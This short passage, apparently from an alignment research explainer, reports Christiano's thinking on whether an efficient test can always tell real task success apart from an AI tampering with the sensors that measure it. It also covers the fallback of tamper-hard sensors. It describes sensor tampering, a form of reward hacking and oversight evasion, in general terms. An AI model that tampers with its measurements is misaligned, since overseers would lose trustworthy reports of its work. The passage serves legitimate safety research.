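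Christiano had no example of two clearly different mechanisms that no known efficient test can distinguish. He guessed there was about a 20% chance of a general theorem that an efficient test always exists and that this is enough to rule out tampering. If no efficient test exists in some case, interpretability can't supply one, however well auditors understand the network. Developers would then need something else, such as sensors so hard to tamper with that doing the real task is easier.
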